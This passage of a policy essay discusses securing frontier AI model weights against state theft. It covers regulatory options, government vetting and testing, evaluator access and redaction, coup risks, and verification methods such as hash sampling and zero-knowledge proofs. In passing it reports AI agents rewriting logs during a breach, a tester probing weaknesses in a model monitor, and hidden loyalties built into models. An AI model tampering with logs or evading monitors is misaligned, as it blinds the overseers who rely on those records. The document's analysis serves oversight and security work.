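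Anthropic said in September that AI now lets lone operators run hacking campaigns on a scale that once required a state (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). AI also helps defenders. OpenAI used its own models to examine the recording device and work out who had planted it.

### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that a state will steal its best model. The theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would cut the chance to 5%. On average, it would save the company $250 million a year (5% of $5 billion), so a company that considers only its own losses would refuse. It would save society as a whole $2.75 billion a year (5% of $55 billion), so refusing would be bad for the public. With these invented figures, the company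 would pay only if its own loss from a theft were above $20 billion.

Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applied this idea to AI security in a 2025 submission to the government. It wrote that the industry was underinvesting in protection against states and called this "a clear market failure" (IFP 2025). According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what staff can see, all of which could slow development. Such delays make the problem worse, because a developer that accepts them alone may lose ground to rivals that don't.

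There are good reasons to expect frontier AI developers to have decent security. The company that spent heavily on a model arguably has the strongest interest in guarding it. A competitor with stolen weights could undercut its prices, criminals could demand a ransom, and since November Anthropic has had shareholders who would punish a public breach.

Companies have much less commercial reason to protect their models from spies than from criminals or rivals. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and quietly uses it to break into power companies, the developer loses hardly any customers and may never find out. The commercial motive is therefore weakest where the harm to the public could be greatest. These incentives would probably lead companies to defend themselves fairly well against criminals and rivals but not well enough to stop a state, which is roughly what the reviews describe.

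Another explanation for the same pattern is that the highest levels are hard to reach, since they need buildings and chips that take years to prepare. But that can't fully explain a shortfall at level 3, which consists mostly of measures a rich company could introduce now. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about risk. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

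An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities and argues that they shouldn't have to face a rival state's intelligence services alone. Requiring companies to protect themselves makes sense if they can but choose not to, but it achieves little without outside help if they are willing but unable. The evidence suggests that the problem is unwillingness up to level 3 and increasingly inability above it.

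### RAND's four arrangements

A second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared ways to raise the companies' security standards. It examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The regimes that worked best had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and real penalties. Gaps in security were more common where any of these was weak.

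They then designed three regimes for AI and added voluntary cooperation as a fourth option:

| Arrangement | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | High | High | Low |
| Conditions for federal customers | The General Services Administration, which helps agencies buy technology | Medium | Medium | Medium |
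| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and others | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

Mandatory standards score highest on security because they would cover every developer of high-risk models and could explicitly require defenses against state attackers. Of the three regimes, only this one includes in-person inspections and break-in tests by government teams. The regulator could also suspend a company's operations. The other two regimes would rely on incident reports, regular scans for known flaws and outside auditors.

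Security conditions on sales to federal customers would bind only companies that want to make those sales. Very strict conditions might drive these companies away, so the conditions would probably be softer. Companies would have even less reason to join an industry certification scheme. But certification might produce rules that fit how AI companies work, and developers may be more willing to follow rules they helped write. Voluntary cooperation imposes no burden, but it would improve security only in particular areas and at the companies that took part.

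These ratings are reasoned judgements about regimes that don't exist, and the highest ones assume a well-run regulator. A mandatory regime also depends on good inspections and on lawmakers renewing it, and some real ones have fallen short. American health care companies have had binding security rules for two decades, but in 2024 criminals got into the payment firm Change Healthcare through a login that lacked a second factor and took data on about 190 million people. Congress let the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023, so its inspectors lost their authority.

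Events since 2025 have exposed problems with the middle two options, federal contract requirements and industry certification. If security rules depended on federal contracts, a quarrel like the Pentagon's with Anthropic could leave one of the two leading developers not bound by them. Industry certification requires competitors to agree on common practices, and they may worry that this breaks competition law. A proposed bill would ease that worry for legitimate security work, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026).

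Mitch and colleagues don't endorse one approach, but they say the case for mandatory standards depends on whether one thinks frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the developers themselves say it could. California already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A sensible first step would be to require level 3 for the most capable models, with inspections, and to set a date for level 4. Two companies already seem close to level 3, which suggests that it is achievable.

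Congress may take years to pass such a law. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) address their proposals to the White House instead, and argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president can act faster than Congress, but a successor can cancel the measures just as fast, as happened to Executive Order 14110. Executive action therefore suits help that the companies want anyway, such as intelligence briefings, but is a poor basis for asking them to spend years building a secure data centre.

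### What only a state can supply

A company can pay for physical security and good engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence agency's messages. If American spies learn that a foreign agency is trying to recruit staff at one developer, the company may only find out through a classified warning. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes that AI companies have asked for closer contact with national security departments. Someone at the company needs a security clearance to receive a classified warning and enough freedom to act on it. If a security chief revokes an engineer's access to the model weights but isn't allowed to say why, the chief will have trouble defending the decision.

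Developers also can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. They can check references and criminal records, but they can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to government vetting programmes. This would help identify applicants who use false identities, and perhaps staff under pressure from a foreign government. But American security clearances are normally for citizens, and many leading AI researchers come from abroad. Allowing only cleared citizens to work on frontier models would exclude many of the companies' best people. Vetting only those who can read or change the weights would affect far fewer.

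The state can also test companies with realistic attacks. In a penetration test, a friendly team tries to break in so that the owner can fix the flaws it finds. Private firms are good at this, as Hacktron showed for $6,500, but no private team has the unpublished flaws, physical surveillance and corrupted suppliers that a top intelligence agency might use. A government team can imitate more of these methods, so its tests would be the best available evidence of whether a company has reached level 4.

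*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the NSA offer voluntary threat detection to developers and to the data centres that hold their weights. It also proposes a small trial of highly secured inference to test what such protection costs and whether it works. IFP wants the NSA and CISA to share their techniques for finding hidden flaws in very large codebases. The trial is probably the most useful of these proposals, because people disagree about how much level 5 security would slow a company down and nobody yet knows the answer.

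### What companies and critics fear

Tighter security slows research, and the companies can't avoid this drawback entirely. It matters most if a rival country does not slow down. But if a developer moves fast with poor security, the rival may steal its research. The slowdown would also matter less if the same rules applied to every leading American developer, because none would fall behind the others.

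Strict rules could also shut out small firms, as Mitch and colleagues warn. If proper protection cost $200 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would equal 0.5% of the roughly $40 billion that Anthropic spends annually on computing, at its recent rate, but 40% of the budget of a newcomer with $500 million. Mitch and colleagues would match the requirements to each developer's risk and means. Means should count for less than risk, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if it came from a small company. A newcomer that trains a model capable of hacking a bank could rent space in a data centre that already meets the standard, which would be cheaper than building one.

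The fear of state control is harder to answer, because the administration has already restricted who can use some models. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. On the same day, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, two weeks after an order forced it offline, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

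These restrictions concerned who could use the models, not how the companies guarded them. But a developer that has faced them may hesitate to invite the same government to test its networks and vet its staff, because a report of weak security could be used to justify the next restriction. Congress could reduce that fear by having one agency help companies fix flaws and another control releases, and by barring the first from sharing its findings with the second unless a theft is under way. It could also specify in law what level of security is enough for a company to operate, so that an official who dislikes a company can't keep raising the standard.

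## Where visibility and security conflict and where they support each other

A government that helps AI developers with their security has to learn how they protect their models, and a spy who obtains that knowledge can use it to break in. Evaluators and auditors create a similar risk whenever a developer gives them an account, a badge or a confidential document. But a government that knows nothing about a developer's defences can't tell whether they work.

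### Outsiders as a way in

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general sale, so that they could find flaws in their own software. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model that same day through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The essay doesn't suggest that the group took the weights. If the group could only send queries, Anthropic could end the breach by cutting off the access, but it had apparently still lost control over who could use the model.

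The contractor wasn't there to check on Anthropic, but an evaluator's account could fail in the same way. Attackers have already targeted one evaluator, METR. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key for running publicly available models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either incident. The next attempt could matter more, because six METR staff now have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

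Even shallow access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a model may be able to work out parts of its design, recover some of its training data or distil it. Developers already accept this risk from millions of customers, so security is a weak reason to refuse a dozen evaluators the same access. This argument doesn't extend to logs, staff and internal models, because customers never get access to those.

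Outsiders can also make a company safer. A METR tester spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found weaknesses that a misbehaving model, or an intruder controlling one, might have used. An outsider's visit can raise or lower the overall risk, depending mainly on what the visitor can take away.

### Files that governments keep

Attackers also target government records. A US programme required chemical plants with dangerous materials to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about their weak points and security measures. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, but CISA kept the files in an online database. In January 2024 an intruder got into that database through a flawed remote-access device made by Ivanti. CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's devices days earlier.

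CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder copied anything. But it could not rule out that the intruder had seen plants' vulnerability assessments, their security plans and personal details of people the plants had submitted for vetting. CISA notified the plants in June, about five months after the intrusion.

A similar database for AI would cover only a few companies, but foreign intelligence services would want it badly. If a developer has reached RAND's security level 4 but an agency stores the developer's complete security plan on a level 2 server, an attacker can study the plan without getting past the developer's defences. Inspectors should therefore read such plans on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, such as which required controls are missing.

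The case also shows why agencies need deadlines for deleting files. CISA was still holding sensitive records six months after it lost the authority to run the programme that collected them. A two-year-old security plan has little use for oversight, but it may still help an intruder if the server room is in the same place.

None of this justifies withholding everything from governments, because a test score or an incident timeline is much less useful to a thief than a plan of the developer's network.

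### Who decides what evaluators publish

Visibility and security can also conflict over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

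The companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it removes secret details and lets evaluators tell readers when it has made large cuts.

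There are good reasons for some redaction. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A report on a weak safeguard, for example, could show criminals how to get round it before anyone fixes it.

Evaluators want control over publication because, without it, readers have to trust the judgement of evaluators chosen by the companies. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing the evidence lets outside scientists tell good evaluators from those who are friendly to the companies. Publication also helps developers copy each other's safety practices. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so she has a professional interest in how evaluators work, but her proposal would also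 expose her organisation's mistakes.

Cotra adds that developers learn about each other's work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. This supports both her case and Anthropic's, since rivals can copy what a report explains, whether that is how a company monitors its models or how it speeds up its research.

A right to publish doesn't guarantee that the public sees much evidence. Anthropic could veto or redact the whole text of METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. In November METR had much deeper access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, but Anthropic cut most of the key evidence. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk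 report, so there was probably less to remove. Evaluators with deeper access will often know more that they can't publish.

Deciding what to redact is hardest when the sensitive information is itself the measure of risk. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also called a speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. "Less than two" was a defensible summary of this evidence, but, as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have told readers more.

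METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Strict security reduces the number of people who can steal a model, but it may also leave fewer people able to notice when those in charge misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme version of this. People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these helpers, a small group might need far fewer of them.

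Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others later rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models that are exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Their proposed safeguards include auditing models for hidden loyalties, recording how people use them and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also want strong security, because it makes secret tampering harder.

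One objection is that no single company's lead lasts long enough, since open-weight models follow within months. An unreleased model may have a longer lead, though, and automated research could extend it. A second objection is that a model can't occupy a parliament or make an army obey, at least until armed forces depend heavily on AI. A coup by a company's leaders alone is therefore hard to imagine today, but this objection is weaker for a head of state who already commands an army. Finally, sharing dangerous capabilities with more institutions gives more people the chance to misuse or leak them.

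These objections make a coup in the near future seem unlikely, but smaller abuses would require much less. An executive could use an unreleased model to break into a rival's email, or a government could use one to monitor journalists. A company therefore needs witnesses even if nobody there would attempt a coup.

Suppose each person who could see such an abuse has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 potential witnesses, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five, it is about 10%. A security officer wants the smaller group because fewer people could disclose what they see, and an abuser would want it for the same reason.

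Much of this conflict disappears if the company separates access to the weights from access to logs of their use. Very few people need to be able to copy a model, but a larger group, including outside evaluators, could see who is running it and for what purpose. The logs can contain secrets, so some of those people might see only summaries, with the right to ask for more. Senior executives should not be able to edit the logs or turn off logging.

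Secrecy in government creates similar problems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published legal powers with the American executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews. It warns that decisions about access are moving to a small group of national security officials. Without a common standard, each company also has to negotiate with the government alone, so a company already in a dispute has little power to refuse.

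The administration's unpublished review framework increases these worries. Representative Lori Trahan has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). But a civilian agency would not be enough by itself. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, yet its staff were still reporting informally to the White House in November.

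A second government can provide a check on American officials, but only if it gets access to the models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute, raising fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 later in the year, but British testers still depend on the company's consent, so they can't reliably provide that check.

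### Audits need security

An audit is useful only if the product people use is the one the auditor examined. Britain had trouble confirming this for equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment for British networks. In 2019 the centre's oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the staff still couldn't be confident that the networks were running the code they had read. Huawei's process for turning source code into working software was too inconsistent for them to check.

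The problem didn't require any deception by Huawei, and AI developers could have it too. A company might give an auditor one checkpoint and release a later one, or an intruder might alter the model after the audit. Comparing hashes (file fingerprints) of the weights isn't enough to rule this out, because a server could report one file's hash while running another. Chips built for confidential computing can sign a statement of what they have loaded, which makes such a switch much harder.

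The auditor also has to check the safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, so an auditor who only compares weights might not learn which safeguards customers get. The logs need protection too, because a model could rewrite them, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face breach, and an auditor who relies on them could then reach the wrong conclusion.

### Security needs outside checks

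Developers' security claims need to be checked. The reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic could not verify them if, as Anthropic said, the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. An evaluator with such access could count the accounts that can read the weights, or try to copy out a dummy file the size of the weights and see whether anyone notices. Charnock and colleagues suggest extending embedded assessments to the security of weights.

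Security teams and regulators both need to know which models exist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of all internal models, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly, and more strictly protect any that pose more risk than the company's best public model. The essay notes that Anthropic's February 2026 inventory apparently grouped variants of Claude Opus 4.6 under that one name. With such a list, a regulator wouldn't know that a more dangerous variant existed, and a security team might give every variant the same protection.

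### A slowdown needs both

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. Suppose several developers went further and agreed not to train a stronger model for 90 days. If a rival outside the agreement stole the leader's latest checkpoint on the tenth day, it could continue the training itself, and the developers in the agreement would be under pressure to resume. Strong security would make it safer for them to wait.

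But strong security would make it easier to hide cheating on a slowdown. A company could continue training in a sealed data centre while its competitors kept their promise. The competitors would need an outsider to confirm what the chips were doing, which is another job that Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded evaluators. A slowdown therefore needs facilities that are secure against theft but still open to inspectors.

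Even with both visibility and security, open-weight developers outside the agreement could use a 90-day slowdown to catch up without stealing anything, since they currently trail public models by only about 90 days.

### Arrangements that try to serve both

A reading room on company premises lets evaluators examine secret material without taking it away. Anthropic has roughly this arrangement with METR, supplying the evaluators' hardware and office space. But the company also controls the room. An employee who watches evaluators work can see which suspicions they are pursuing, and other staff may be less willing to talk. The company could instead record what the evaluators open, and let an outside party release the recording only if there is evidence of a leak.

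Confidential reports with public summaries are easier to arrange, and they work if someone who has read both versions can say publicly whether the summary misleads. METR already does part of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

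Giving each redaction a reason and an expiry date would be a sensible next step. A commercial secret might stay hidden for six months, by which time many competitors will have caught up, while a description of a weakness would stay hidden until the company fixed it. The government should receive the unredacted risk findings, because otherwise a company could keep the most worrying evidence from everyone who could act on it.

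Some computing methods let an outsider check a claim without seeing the underlying data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one for training. A simplified version works like this:

1. The developer divides a training run into segments and gives the inspector a hash of each segment's records as it finishes. The hashes reveal practically nothing, but the developer can't change the records later without the inspector noticing.
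2. The inspector picks 30 segments at random.
3. The inspector reruns them on the developer's premises and compares the results with the records, allowing for small rounding differences.

If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, an inspector who picked 30 at random would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of picking at least one falsified segment. If it had falsified only one in 100, the chance would be about 26%. The method is therefore good at catching large lies about training compute, which matter most. But it can't find a training run on computers the inspector doesn't know about.

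Confidential computing could help a government test a developer's model when both sides have secrets. The government may not want to show the developer its classified questions about nuclear weapons, and the developer won't hand over its weights. If both load their material into a protected area of a chip, the test can run there and output only the scores. The questions also stay useful, because the developer can't train on them. However, until chips resist physical tampering, each side has to trust whoever holds the machine.

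A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct, can keep some of the inputs secret, and needs no trusted machine. A developer could use one to prove that a particular answer came from the audited weights without revealing them. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, describes a system that took up to 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large, so proving every answer from a public service is impractical for now, though an auditor might check a few.

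These methods can confirm a number but can't show whether it was the right one to ask for. For example, a perfect proof of how much compute a company used would not reveal that its staff had ignored an alarm. Reading rooms are better for discovering such problems, and they can be used now.

### Who should receive what

Most conflicts between visibility and security are easier to resolve when a law distinguishes between recipients, because they need different amounts of detail. For example, officials need the exact training compute figure to decide whether a law applies, but the public can learn most of what it needs from a range. Incident reports are harder to handle because the victim needs to know at once, but publishing the method too early could help someone repeat the attack.

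| Item | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Government testers and independent evaluators in full, and the public as scores and conclusions | Experts have to check the tests, but the public doesn't need working exploits or instructions for making weapons |
| Incident details | The government and any victims immediately, other developers once the cause is known, and the public after a fix or a fixed deadline | Victims have to protect themselves, and a deadline stops a company from delaying publication indefinitely |
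| Training compute | The government and auditors exactly, and the public as a range | Officials have to apply legal thresholds, but exact figures could help competitors |
| Security plans | A few vetted inspectors on company premises, with only their findings going to the government and an overall rating to the public | A central collection of plans would be a target, as the chemical database was |
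| Weights | No outside body by default, with testers running the model on machines the developer controls | Testers can do most of their work without a copy, and nobody can recall a stolen one |
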